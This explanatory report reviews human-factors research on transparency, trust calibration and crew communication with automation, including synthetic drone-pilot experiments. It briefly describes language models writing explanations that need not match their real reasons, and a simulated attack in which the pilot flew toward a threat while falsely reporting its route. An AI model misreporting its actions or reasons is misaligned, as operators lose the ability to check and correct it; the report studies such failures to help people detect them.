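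In the 2018 paper, participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles with help from RoboLeader, a program that recommended route changes. One version gave only the recommendation. Another added a reason, such as dense fog ahead. The most detailed version also showed how old the report behind that reason was, for instance one hour.

In the first of two experiments, participants had no other information about the new route. When the display gave the reason for the program's advice, they chose routes better and accepted the advice less complacently, and their workload did not rise. When the display also gave the age of the report, they did about as badly as with no reason at all. Yet they reported more trust in the version with no reason and the version with both the reason and the report's age than in the version with the reason alone.

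The age of the report was hard to use, because an hour-old report of fog might no longer be correct. The extra detail may have made the recommendation look well founded without giving participants a way to test it. In the bridge example, the operator could use the age of the weather report only because she also saw how much extra fuel a headwind would require.

The second experiment gave participants information about both routes. This time the reasons harmed people who described themselves as prone to complacency more than they helped anyone else. How much an operator likes an explanation is therefore a poor guide to its value, and the same explanation may affect two operators differently.

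Confidence estimates, which are meant to tell the operator when to be careful, had no overall benefit in the 2024 experiment. When confidence was lower, participants rejected more of the wrong advice, but also more of the correct advice. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, also found no benefit from confidence estimates in a simplified task about avoiding collisions at sea. In another experiment, they explained beforehand which features of the situation the aid used for its recommendations. Participants then followed the aid more and performed better. Explaining the aid during training also avoids taking the operator's attention during the work.

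People also have trouble with probabilities. A rise in the chance of success from 95 to 99 percent looks slight, but it cuts the chance of failure to a fifth. Chen and colleagues recommended ranges and graphics instead of bare numbers, along with special training for extreme values. They acknowledged that researchers had not settled on the best way to show uncertainty.

A designer unsure how much to show might let the operator choose. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues tested this in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025) and found that people who could choose their level of transparency used the automation no more accurately than people with a fixed setting. In the first experiment, 73 undergraduates each worked through 150 missions in which they had to pick the better of two unmanned vehicles. A well-chosen fixed display worked as well for students, but experienced operators might be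 better at choosing what they need to see.

### Information about the operator

A machine also needs information about the people it works with. For example, the "picture taken" button in the drone crew's design signals to the flight program that the photographer has finished. *Two-way transparency* means that people and machines can each get the information they need about the other's goals, reasons and expectations.

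The 2018 paper added this second direction, from operator to machine, to Chen's model. Suppose a planner routes a convoy around a valley because an old report places enemy troops there, but the operator has newer intelligence that the troops have left. If the display only gives her information, she can accept the long route or reject it and plan her own. In a two-way design, she can remove the constraint that the convoy must avoid the valley, and the planner recalculates the route. She can do this only if she can see the constraint, so communication in this direction depends on the machine showing its reasons.

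The squad robot had part of such a system. Its display showed what the robot had detected the soldiers doing, so they could notice if it had mistaken taking cover for resting, but they couldn't correct the mistake through the display. The 2018 paper describes a plan to add a way to do this, and leaves testing whether it would help to a later experiment.

Buttons and typed messages are explicit, but they take up the operator's time. Sensors that track her heart rate or eye movements would not, but a fast pulse could mean either that she is overloaded or that she has just run up the stairs. In *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming*, Holder, Huang and colleagues also suggest letting users tune the machine. For example, a crew searching for survivors could set its image software to miss as few people as possible, accepting more false alarms in return.

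Holder and colleagues note that machines are worse than people at recognising when someone needs information but hasn't asked for it. They add that far fewer studies have examined how information flows from people to machines than the reverse. The case for two-way transparency therefore rests more on reasoning about teamwork than on measured gains.

### Reasons written by language models

When a conventional planner rejects drone A because the drone has no night camera, the display can take that reason directly from the calculation. A language model writes its reasons as text, with no guarantee that the text matches what led it to choose the action. It can justify a wrong recommendation as fluently as a right one, so Wood's warning about misleading explanations is especially relevant to language models.

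The 2025 experiments by Gegoff, Pharmer and Tatasciore and their colleagues used conventional decision aids, so their results apply only partly to language-model agents. Pharmer's participants benefited from knowing in advance which features the aid relied on, but nobody can list those features as confidently for a language model. Gegoff's result is more encouraging because it suggests that people can make good use of extra information when they have a recommendation to compare it with. But the information has to be correct, and a language model that is wrong about fuel, for example, may repeat the error in its explanation.

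Designers can reduce this risk by having ordinary software show the relevant data beside the agent's explanation, so that the operator can check the explanation against something the language model didn't write. If the agent writes that drone B has enough fuel, the display can show the reading from B's fuel gauge. If it writes that it is holding the drone at 200 metres, the display can show the altimeter reading and the last command the agent sent.

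An experiment can directly measure whether written reasons help operators catch errors. Operators would receive the same recommendations with and without reasons, and the experimenters would count the wrong recommendations operators accepted and the right ones they rejected. In Mercado's experiment, the agent was wrong only because it lacked outside information. A test for language models would also need cases where the agent had the right information but misreported it and gave a reason that sounded just as good.

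## Matching trust to reliability

An operator can accept a wrong recommendation or reject a right one, and a display that prevents one of these mistakes may encourage the other. Human factors researchers call relying on a machine too much *misuse* and relying on it too little *disuse*. Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation*, whose definition of trust still dominates the field, gives examples of both. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

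Lee and See thought that both problems depend partly on trust, which they defined as the attitude of expecting that a machine or a person will help in an uncertain and risky situation. Lyons and colleagues define trust as the willingness to accept vulnerability, which Lee and See would call an intention that follows from this attitude. Trust matters most when a machine is too complex for its operator to understand fully, because the operator still has to decide whether to rely on it.

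### What trust rests on

Lee and See described three bases for trust. *Performance* is what the machine does and how reliably it does it, *process* is how it works, and *purpose* is what its designers built it for. A drone pilot might trust target-recognition software because it labelled the last 50 vehicles correctly, because she knows it distinguishes trucks from tanks by their heat patterns, or because its developers designed it for deserts and she is flying over one.

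A new operator has not yet seen the system's performance, so she can base her trust only on what she has learned about its process and purpose from the manual or her training. Trust with only one basis is fragile. If the pilot knows only the software's record, she cannot judge after its first wrong label whether more will follow. If she also knows that camouflage nets hide heat, she can attribute the error to the net and keep relying on the software for uncovered vehicles. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) applied the same three bases in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* to trace how trust changed during normal autonomous flights.

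Trust can match a machine's reliability on average and still be miscalibrated. Suppose the software labels 95 percent of vehicles correctly by day and 65 percent at dusk, and the pilot always expects it to be right 80 percent of the time. If she flies equally often in both conditions, her trust is exactly right on average, but she will tend to check too much by day and too little at dusk. Lee and See would say that her trust has poor *resolution*, because it stays the same when the machine's capability changes a lot. It also lacks *specificity*, because she applies one judgement to the whole system at all times instead of judging each function in the current conditions.

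Operators can trust machines selectively. In 1990s experiments with simulated process plants, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently.

### Measuring trust and measuring reliance

Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is observable behavior. A drone pilot may trust the autopilot but fly by hand because setting it up would take too long, or distrust it but use it because she has three other drones to watch. Reliance also depends on how confident she is in her own ability. Lee and See cite a study in which a navigation aid's errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city, where they were surer of their own knowledge.

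*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) sorts trust measures into questionnaires, behaviour and physiological signals. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* used the first two. Participants rated 12 statements such as "The system is reliable" on a seven-point scale. The researchers also calculated how often participants agreed with the aid when it reported a dangerous item (compliance) and when it reported none (reliance, in a narrower sense than usual). Neither rate measures whether the aid was right. If the aid flags 40 bags and the screener agrees about 30 of them, her compliance is 75 percent. If it clears 160 and she agrees about 152, her reliance is 95 percent.

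Physiological measures include heart rate, sweating, brain activity and eye movements, and are as hard to interpret for trust as they are for workload.

Trust ratings and behaviour are often correlated, though *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* notes that the strength of the correlation varies widely. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes studies in which the two diverged. In one, people answered comprehension questions with help from a chatbot, and their stated trust differed so much from their behaviour that the researchers described a "trust reliance paradox". Behaviour alone is also ambiguous. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out that two people may both decide to rely on a machine even though only one thinks highly of it.

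### A running tally of successes and failures

Most experiments measure trust once, at the end. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, wanted to predict it after every task from the machine's record. They represent trust as a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each level of trust between 0 and 1 is. Two numbers, α and β, determine its shape, and the predicted trust is its average:

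predicted trust = α ÷ (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed weight to α, and each failure adds a fixed weight to β. The starting values and weights differ from person to person. For most people in Guo and Yang's data, failures had a larger weight than successes.

Suppose a pilot starts with α and β both at 2, and that a success adds 1 while a failure adds 3.

| | α | β | Predicted trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
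| At the start | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| After eight successes | 10 | 2 | 0.83 |
| After one failure | 10 | 5 | 0.67 |
| After 15 more successes | 25 | 5 | 0.83 |
| After a second failure | 25 | 8 | 0.76 |

The first failure lowers her trust to where it was after two successes, erasing the gains from the last six. Regaining them takes 15 successes, because each new outcome changes her trust less as the record grows. For the same reason, the second failure lowers her trust only about half as much as the first.

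In the long run her trust settles at a level that depends on the machine's reliability, r, and the two weights:

final trust = (r × success weight) ÷ (r × success weight + (1 − r) × failure weight)

With this pilot's weights, trust in a machine that succeeds 90 percent of the time ends up at 0.75. If she means this rating as an estimate of the machine's reliability, experience will never fully correct it, because she counts each failure three times. But she may instead be expressing how bad a failure would be for her.

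The order of events also makes no difference in the model. One failure followed by eight successes gives the same 10/15 as eight successes followed by one failure. Lee and See report that in experiments, early unreliability kept trust and reliance low even after the machine improved. Guo and Yang also count all failures equally, whereas Lee and See report that a small unpredictable fault can damage trust more than a large constant one, which operators can learn to work around.

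### How well the model predicts

Guo and Yang tested the model on existing data from 39 people. Each person steered four simulated drones and checked the drones' pictures for threats, completing 100 trials in about an hour. The drones' threat detection was 70, 80 or 90 percent reliable, and participants rated their trust after every trial. To predict one person's ratings, Guo and Yang learned typical starting values and weights from the other 38, then gave the model that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that.

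The average error was 0.072 on the scale from 0 to 1. Two older models had errors of 0.101 and 0.139, but Guo and Yang gave both only data on the drones' performance, and one of them normally also uses information about when people step in. They did not compare their model with a guess that trust stays where the person last reported it. That guess might have been accurate, since most participants' trust eventually settled.

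The model was meant to avoid repeated questions to the operator, but it was more accurate when it had more of the operator's answers. Its error was 0.059 when it received participants' ratings every second trial and 0.085 when it received them every 25th. Guo and Yang also assumed that the machine's reliability stays constant and that the operator learns immediately whether it succeeded. However, a software update can change the machine's reliability, and in many real missions nobody learns for hours whether a label was correct.

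Some participants did not fit the pattern, including a few whose trust swung widely and four who almost always reported very low trust whatever the drones did. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) found that a single model for everybody made larger errors in the worst cases, while individual models could fit a person's earlier responses too closely and predict the later ones poorly. Grouping supervisors who respond alike looked like a promising compromise.

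The model predicts people's trust ratings with an error of 0.072, which is small enough to distinguish a confident operator from a suspicious one. Guo and Yang did not test whether it also predicts that an operator will miss the next false label.

### Repairing trust after a failure

A machine regains trust most directly by working properly again. According to Lee and See, trust recovers gradually after a temporary fault. With a permanent fault, trust keeps falling until operators understand the fault and learn to accommodate it.

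Trust can stop recovering if the operator stops using the machine. An operator who has taken over a pump by hand no longer sees how well the automatic controller would run it, so she sees no new successes that could restore her trust. Designers could avoid this by showing her, as she works, what the controller would have done. Warning systems and other machines that only supply information pose less of this problem, because people can watch them without relying on them.

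Experiments have also tested apologies, denials, explanations and promises by robots. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) summarises evidence that an apology in which the robot takes the blame works better than a denial, which can be worse than saying nothing. Promises are risky because trust falls more sharply if the robot breaks one. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a navigation experiment in which the most effective explanation blamed outside factors, which seems to contradict the evidence for accepting blame. The experiments differ in their tasks and type of failure, so neither result is a general rule. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) reports that a 2022 review by Esterwood and Robert found no strategy that was consistently best. Apologies worked better soon after the failure, and explanations worked less well when the failure was severe.

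Verbal attempts to repair trust also become less effective as failures repeat. Esterwood and Robert tested all four strategies over several failures, and none restored trust to its original level.

Experiments on trust repair usually count a rise in trust as success, but the rise is only good if the machine is reliable enough to justify it. Suppose a drone turns the wrong way because of a bad sensor, and a technician replaces the sensor. Telling the pilot about the replacement gives her a sound reason to trust the drone again. But if the error came from the navigation program and will happen again, an apology that restores her trust leads her to misuse the drone by relying on it too much. The most useful explanation would tell her when to expect the error, even if her trust stayed lower in those conditions.

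### Teaching the machine's limits

Operators could learn about a machine's weaknesses before the first failure. Researchers tried this in a Wizard of Oz study with 30 crews, each made up of two people and a supposed autonomous agent flying a simulated drone. Some crews had training that emphasised the agent's shortcomings, some practised coordination, and the rest had ordinary training. The researchers then introduced failures during the missions.

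Crews who had learned about the agent's shortcomings reported that their trust held up better over time, but they performed no better than crews with ordinary training. Coordination training did improve performance, helping crews photograph targets faster and overcome more of the agent's failures. Knowing that a teammate may fail evidently doesn't teach a crew how to respond when it does. With about ten crews for each kind of training, the study could also have missed a modest benefit from learning about the shortcomings.

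Practicing without the machine may also keep operators from trusting it too much. Lee and See describe a 1996 flight simulation in which participants flew, managed fuel and relied on automation to monitor the engines. Monitoring the engines manually for ten minutes made participants substantially better at noticing later automation failures.

Trainers can change how much operators trust a machine just by what they say about it. Webb and Hunt cite a 2023 experiment in which what people were told about a chatbot beforehand influenced how trustworthy, empathetic and effective they found it. A briefing can therefore mislead operators as well as calibrate their trust. The National Academies recommended structured simulator practice that includes disruptions and unusual cases, so that operators see the machine's limits for themselves. They added that researchers still had to find out which methods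 work.

### Enough trust for the task

Webb and Hunt think researchers have concentrated too much on repairing trust after a breach. The trust a team needs changes with the situation, even if nobody has made a mistake. An operator may trust a slow rover enough to let it map an empty building alone, but not enough to let it work among injured people. Webb and Hunt call their alternative *trust satisficing*, which means keeping the team's trust at a level good enough for the current task.

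When trust doesn't match what the task requires, the team has three options. It can raise trust, for example by having the robot explain itself. It can lower trust, for example with a warning that the next task is close to the robot's limits. Or it can reduce the amount of trust the task requires by giving a person more control. If a drone that has been unreliable has to fly near civilians, its operator can steer it herself so that she doesn't have to rely on it as much.

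Before the mission, the team members report how much they trust the robots, learn how the robots make decisions, and agree on the conditions for handing control to a person. During the mission, each robot estimates its teammates' trust from signs such as how often they override it, how closely they watch it and how far away they stay. Afterwards, the team compares these estimates with what happened and considers whether another response would have worked better.

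In an earlier experiment by Webb, Hunt and colleagues, 22 people each searched a large room with two robots while the researchers deliberately interrupted communication. One participant complained that a robot had not come to help and said, "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust." Changes in trust correlated with how closely the person's movements were synchronised with those of the robot they used most. This suggests a robot might detect a loss of trust from movement, but a correlation in 22 people is a weak basis for changing a robot's behaviour during a rescue.

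The framework is an outline, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Webb and Hunt rule out questionnaires during real missions because crews would not welcome them, so their robots would lack the ratings that kept Guo and Yang's predictions accurate. The signs of trust the robots would use instead are ambiguous. An operator may override a robot because she distrusts it, or because she has just received new orders.

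Judging whether trust is "good enough" also requires an independent check of the machine's reliability. If a task requires a trust of 0.7 and the robot succeeds only half the time, raising the operator's trust to 0.7 meets the requirement but makes the operator trust the robot too much. Lowering the trust the task requires avoids this problem, so it is the most valuable part of the proposal, provided the operator has the time and awareness to take control.

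### Is trust the right target?

Some researchers prefer to assess operators by their behavior rather than their reported trust. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, argue that trust ratings don't show whether people rely on AI appropriately, which means following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. They reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance directly, most of them published between 2023 and 2025.

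In many of these experiments, the participant gives an answer, sees the AI's advice, and can then change her answer. Suppose an operator labels 100 vehicles as friendly or enemy this way, with the following invented results.

| Her first label | Software's label | Vehicles | Correct final labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 70 | 70 |
| Wrong | Right | 15 | 9 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 |
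| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 |

Her final label matched the software's in 90 cases, but in 70 of these both were right from the start, so those cases can't be used to assess how well she judged its advice. The cases where they first disagreed are more informative. She accepted the software's correction in nine of the 15 cases where she needed it (60 percent), but kept her own correct answer in only four of the ten where the software was wrong (40 percent). She finished with 83 correct labels, more than the 80 she managed alone but fewer than the software's 85.

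A trust questionnaire could not have shown this, so the critics are right that reliance is the better test of a design. Trust ratings can still help explain the result. If an operator rejects good advice, a designer needs to know whether she distrusts the software, overrates herself or has no time to read the advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes a system that uses trust as a signal rather than a goal. Users rate their trust after each of 30 decisions, and the AI changes its behaviour in response.

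The experiments offer designers only modest help so far. Raees and Papangelis report that attempts to improve reliance helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. Measures that made people think harder about the task or gave them a second opinion tended to help, but showing the AI's uncertainty did not. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices and seven used a simulated AI, so the results may not apply to a licensed reactor operator. Such an operator also rarely has time to make every decision twice, as the method requires.

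A single missed error is poor evidence of misuse. An operator with several tasks can't check everything, and Lee and See cite the argument that even the best division of attention will miss some failures. A fairer test would be whether the operator checked most often where errors were likely or serious.

Reliance can also be correct only if there is a correct answer, and Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that many decisions don't have one. Their example is a hiker in fog with a storm approaching. An AI tool correctly tells her which of two paths is shorter, but that path has no shelter, and she slips in the rain and injures her head. She relied correctly on correct advice, but waiting, turning back or asking someone with more experience never came up in the exchange.

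Benk and Sokol borrow decision theory's distinction between *small-world* and *large-world* problems. In a small-world problem, people know the options and possible outcomes, and can in principle find out the probabilities. In a large-world problem, they lack some of this information and may not have settled their goals. Calibrating trust makes sense for small worlds, but in large ones Benk and Sokol want the AI to help people work out their goals, their options and how to choose, including whether to delegate the choice to a machine at all.

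Control rooms and cockpits contain both kinds of problem. Whether a valve is open has a definite answer, and an operator's trust in the software that reports it should match how often the software is right. When no procedure covers an accident, there may be no response that anyone could identify as correct at the time. Benk and Sokol don't claim that trust is irrelevant, and they admit that their alternative is hard to evaluate because people judge a decision by how it turned out. They offer no experiment, but a test might have experienced crews rate how well a colleague framed an unfamiliar problem, without telling them the outcome.

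## Passing information within the crew

An operator who trusts a colleague's judgement may still get information from that colleague too late to use it. Crew members can *push* information by offering it before anyone asks, or *pull* it by asking for it. A navigator pushes information when she sends the pilot the height limits for the next target as soon as the drone leaves the last one. If she doesn't, the pilot has to notice that he lacks the limits, type a question and wait for the answer while the drone keeps flying.

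Pulling information from a crewmate depends on knowing what to ask. The pilot can ask about height limits because targets often have them, but he won't ask about a target that headquarters added a minute ago. The navigator has to anticipate that he needs to know about it, which she can do only if she understands his job and not just her own.

Accurate messages can mislead a crew member if they are badly timed. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) gives an example from a drone crew that communicates by text. The navigator writes that the next waypoint is an exit. Before she can add that it has no restrictions, the photographer asks the pilot to climb above 3,000 feet to photograph the current target. The pilot may think this request applies to the exit, and the navigator's second message would then seem to contradict it.

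### A program in the pilot's seat

The example comes from instructions for people about to fly with the synthetic teammate, the program that replaces the pilot in a three-member crew. The US Air Force Research Laboratory built the program, and Cooke's group tested it in a simulator in Arizona.

A mission lasts up to 40 minutes and usually has 11 or 12 targets. For each target, the navigator first sends the pilot its name and any limits on height and speed. The pilot and the photographer then negotiate a height and speed that suit the camera, and afterwards the photographer tells both colleagues whether the picture is good. The pilot needs information from both colleagues before every picture, so if either is silent, the whole crew waits.

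The crews typed their messages because the program handled text better than speech. In an earlier experiment with 20 all-human crews, those who typed did not score significantly worse than those who talked over headsets. But recipients took 10.5 seconds on average to open a typed message, and crews with shorter delays performed better. Asking for missing information therefore takes longer by text than by voice.

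The synthetic pilot was a cognitive model, a program designed to reach decisions through steps like those of human thought. Its developers built it with ACT-R, a framework that imitates mental processes such as retrieving a memory. The model had about 2,400 if-then rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. One component interpreted messages, another composed replies, and a third flew the aircraft. All three used a fourth, which tracked the current situation.

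Despite this vocabulary, the program had trouble with the varied ways people write. The researchers gave its teammates templates made of short, complete sentences and told them to put everything about a waypoint into one message. They also warned them against typing errors, because the program would probably not recognise "haere" as "H-area".

*Can Autonomy be a Good Team Player?* (Cooke, 2019), a set of slides, includes part of a chat log in which the synthetic pilot asks which waypoint follows the current target. The navigator's next message, 81 seconds later, gives a speed limit instead. The waypoint's name arrives after another 58 seconds. The question was clear and well timed, but the synthetic pilot would have had the answer much sooner if the navigator had volunteered it.

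### Three kinds of crew

McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018), in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, compared 30 crews, ten of each kind. Two participants always served as navigator and photographer. The pilot was the program, a third novice, or an experimenter who knew the task well and asked scripted questions to draw out information when the crew needed it. Each crew flew five missions. Cooke and colleagues give the detailed results:

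| Average result | Synthetic pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mission score (maximum 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score (maximum 1,000) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Target processing (maximum 1,000) | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

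The mission score depends mostly on how quickly the crew collects good pictures. Crews with the synthetic pilot did not differ significantly from all-novice crews on this score, and McNeese and colleagues concluded that they performed as well. But they were less efficient at each target, with a target score 46 points lower. This score loses a point for every second the drone spends in the target area and 200 points for a bad or missed picture, so the gap is equivalent to 46 extra seconds per target.

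The comparison also overstates the program's performance. In four missions it stopped interacting with its teammates, even when they wrote to it correctly and on time. The researchers treated the scores from those missions as missing and replaced them with statistical estimates. That is reasonable for studying the program when it works, but a real crew would have had to finish those missions with a pilot that didn't answer. Mission scores also fell between the first mission and the last for crews with the synthetic pilot, while crews with the expert improved.

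In 120 test runs with simple software agents as teammates, the program's flying score averaged 889, higher than the expert's. With human teammates it averaged 608. The breakdowns may explain part of this drop, since the program's scores varied far more than those of the human pilots. Even so, the tests with software teammates were a poor guide to how well it would fly with people.

### How a pilot's habits spread

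Crews usually need to ask one another less as they gain experience. All-novice crews asked about each other's status about 14 times in the first mission and seven times in the last. In crews with the expert, the number fell from about 18 to 13. Crews with the synthetic pilot asked about six times in every mission.

Cooke and colleagues say the synthetic pilot's crews asked for information more than they offered it, but the counts show that they both made fewer inquiries and gave fewer updates than the other crews. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (2019), the programme's summary of its experiments, confirms that all-human crews did more of both. The synthetic pilot's crews differed in that their members exchanged little information and didn't learn to anticipate each other's needs.

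Cooke traces this to the pilot, a program that asked for the information it needed but didn't recognize when its teammates needed information from it. It volunteered little, and the people flying with it stopped volunteering information too. The research programme's term for this is *entrainment*, meaning that one member's way of communicating changes how the others communicate. For example, a navigator who has learned that the pilot will ask for the next waypoint might wait for the question.

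The templates are another possible explanation for why the crews were quieter. They specified what people should write to the pilot and how, and may have discouraged anything else. Entrainment could have had the same effect without templates, but the experiment can't separate the two influences.

The expert's crews show that a pilot can also improve communication. His teammates were novices, like those in the other crews, but he asked them for each piece of information at the right time, and they exchanged the most status updates. He was also the best at flying, so his questions were not the only reason for his crews' higher scores.

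### Telling people that their pilot was a machine

People may communicate differently with a machine because of what it does, or because they know it is a machine. The programme had already tried to isolate the effect of believing that a teammate is a machine. In 20 all-human crews, an ordinary participant flew the drone from another room. The researchers told half the crews that their pilot was synthetic, and the other half that the pilot was a person in a different location.

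Cooke and Myers (2013), in *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate*, reported an early impression that people ignored the supposed machine and sent it terse messages. The full data were less clear. Crews told that the pilot was synthetic sent about as many messages as the others, 109 per mission compared with 102, and had nearly the same mission score. They also rated their pilot higher as a team member and were keener to work with the same one again. Perhaps they expected less of a machine, and the pilot, who was actually an ordinary participant, easily exceeded their expectations.

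These crews also made more suggestions to one another, 696 compared with 511. Cooke and colleagues thought this showed a need to control the machine, but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

In a later analysis, however, *The Impact of Perceived Autonomous Agents on Dynamic Team Behaviors*, Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2018) found that crews with a supposedly synthetic pilot planned less and performed worse. According to the programme's summary, these crews were worse at processing targets. This can be consistent with the earlier account, since a crew can take longer over its targets without a measurable effect on the mission score.

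It is also unclear how many participants believed that the pilot was synthetic. In the "synthetic" group, 90 percent of the navigators and photographers said they had at some point suspected that the pilot was human. The researchers pointed out that the question may have prompted this answer. But if many did see through the deception, the study probably understates the effect of belief. The study still gives some reason to think that calling a pilot "synthetic" can reduce planning even when the pilot fully understands ordinary language.

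### Rigid and unstable crews

Counts of messages don't show whether the messages arrived in a useful order, so the programme also measured timing. For each target it calculated a coordination score:

coordination score = (feedback time − information time) ÷ (feedback time − negotiation time)

Suppose the navigator sends the limits at the start, the pilot and photographer agree on a height at three minutes, and the photographer confirms the picture at five minutes. The score is the time from limits to confirmation divided by the time from agreement to confirmation, which is 5 ÷ 2, or 2.5. If the navigator sends the limits at two minutes instead, the score falls to 3 ÷ 2, or 1.5. A score below 1 means the limits arrived after the pilot and photographer had agreed on a height, too late to be used in their negotiation.

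The researchers then followed how this score changed from target to target and calculated its Lyapunov exponent, which is negative when small disturbances in a pattern die out and positive when they grow. Crews with the synthetic pilot were the most stable by this measure, and novice and expert crews did not differ from each other.

A second method tracks who sends messages and when, but not their content. It divides the mission into minutes, marks who sent something in each minute, and looks for recurring sequences. *Determinism* is the share of recurring moments that belong to a longer repeated sequence. In three sample crews, it was 52 percent with the synthetic pilot, 34 percent with a novice and 47 percent with the expert.

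The programme describes these crews as rigid, unstable and *metastable*. In a rigid crew, the navigator might send the next waypoint only after each picture, even when an urgent new target appears. The members of an unstable crew handle every target differently, so nobody knows when to expect the limits. A metastable crew has habits but can depart from them when the situation changes. The expert's crews fell between the other two on determinism and performed best, which led Cooke to describe a "sweet spot" of stability.

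It is plausible that moderate stability helps crews work well, but the measurements are weak evidence for it. The two methods give different results on whether novice crews were less stable than the expert's. Silence also counts as a pattern, and part of the regularity in the sample crew with the synthetic pilot came from several minutes when nobody wrote anything. The results also vary with the analysis. Cooke and colleagues found no significant difference in determinism between the two groups in the belief experiment, but the later summary describes the crews with the supposedly synthetic pilot as more stable. The expert also differed from the other pilots in skill as well as timing, so moderate stability may have resulted from good work rather than caused it.

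### When displays fail or the pilot gives false answers

Equipment mostly worked in these experiments, but a third study tested what happened when it failed. Twenty crews flew ten missions over two sessions, while a hidden experimenter imitated the synthetic pilot's limited vocabulary. Using a person let the researchers schedule each fault, although a working program might have failed in other ways.

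In every mission after the first, a display lost information at one target and the pilot misunderstood a message at another. The last mission also included a simulated cyber-attack near its end, in which the pilot flew towards a known threat while claiming to be going somewhere else. Cooke reports that crews overcame 65 percent of the display failures, 64 percent of the misunderstandings and 41 percent of the attacks. They got better at handling display failures over time but worse at handling misunderstandings.

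The attack is harder to handle than a blank display because the pilot still answers questions, but falsely. Someone has to compare the pilot's report with the aircraft's actual position and warn the others without being asked. In one high-performing crew, every member wrote more during each failure. In a low-performing crew, the navigator sent nothing while the pilot was misunderstanding its instructions.

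Bhatti, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, looked for a link between volunteering information and trust. They used data from the 30 crews in the training experiment, some of which had learned about the agent's shortcomings beforehand. Each crew flew one routine mission and then four with failures. People volunteered more information when equipment was failing, but their trust in the pilot fell. The navigator volunteered most to the pilot.

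Bhatti and colleagues concluded that volunteering information was associated with greater trust between the two people, but not with greater trust in the agent. However, navigators trusted their photographers less after the failures than before, which complicates the finding for the human pair. The routine mission also always came first, so the effects of the failures can't be separated from those of time spent together. Some messages may have been reactions to visible trouble rather than anticipation. Even if trust and sharing are linked between people, either could cause the other.

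The hidden experimenter never volunteered information because the script didn't allow it. The study therefore can't show whether people would trust a machine more if it offered useful information unprompted, which designers would want to know.

### Limited language or limited teamwork?

The synthetic pilot's trouble with misspellings and abbreviations was a language problem, while its failure to volunteer information was a teamwork problem. Ambiguous messages sometimes made it malfunction. The expert pilot communicated from a narrow script and his crews still did best, so good coordination doesn't require the machine to write freely. However, he understood whatever his teammates wrote.

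Language models avoid most of the older program's trouble with wording, but recent experiments suggest that conversations with them, unlike those between people, do not become more efficient with practice. Wording was therefore probably not the main obstacle.

In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a helper guided a worker through a task by text. When both shared the same view, human helpers needed fewer messages as the trials went on, but AI helpers did not. When they didn't share a view, the AI helpers wrote less over time, apparently because they neglected work such as asking for clarification. A drone crew would have to watch for this, since they could mistake a machine's fewer questions for a sign that it had learned the job.

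*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026) reports a similar problem with models that handle both images and text. One partner described items for the other to identify. When the model gave the descriptions, the pairs used about twice as many words as two people did, and the effort did not fall over repeated rounds. People's attempts to correct misunderstandings sometimes failed. Two people usually settle on a short name for an item and keep using it, which is a simple form of common ground.

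In the field experiments of *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), people who worked with an AI partner sent 56 percent more messages than people who worked with another person. Their messages were more about the task and less about the relationship, and they made 73 percent fewer edits to the text themselves. The increase in messages contrasts with the near-silence in the synthetic pilot's crews. People may have sent more messages partly because they needed them to delegate work they would otherwise have done themselves.

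A quiet or talkative machine doesn't always change how much people say. *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025) placed supportive or contrarian AI members in groups of learners without revealing that they were AI. People in all the groups sent a similar number of messages and shared the conversation about equally. Entrainment may therefore depend on the task. The drone pilot needed information from both colleagues for every target, so its habits affected the whole crew's routine.

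More communication does not necessarily improve a team's results. Weidmann and colleagues found no association between the number of words leaders wrote and their success, whether they led people or AI agents. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) tested teams made up only of AI agents. Stronger models wrote more to each other, but allowing messages did not improve results, and it made teams using one of the models do worse. Most messages were status reports to a lead agent that would receive the workers' results anyway. Volunteering information helps only if the recipient lacks it and can use it.

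*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) provides the best evidence that a language model can contribute to teamwork. In the study, 138 groups of three chose between job candidates. Each member received only some of the facts, so a group could identify the best candidate only by pooling them. When a language model led the discussion, the share of groups that agreed on the right candidate rose from 32.6 to 56.5 percent. The model had neither the candidates' ratings nor the answer. Like the expert pilot with his scripted questions, it helped by getting people to share and use what they knew.

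Unlike people in a hiring discussion, a drone crew can't pause its work while everyone reads. The experiment supports using a language model to prompt people for missing information, but it doesn't show that a busy pilot would welcome the prompts.

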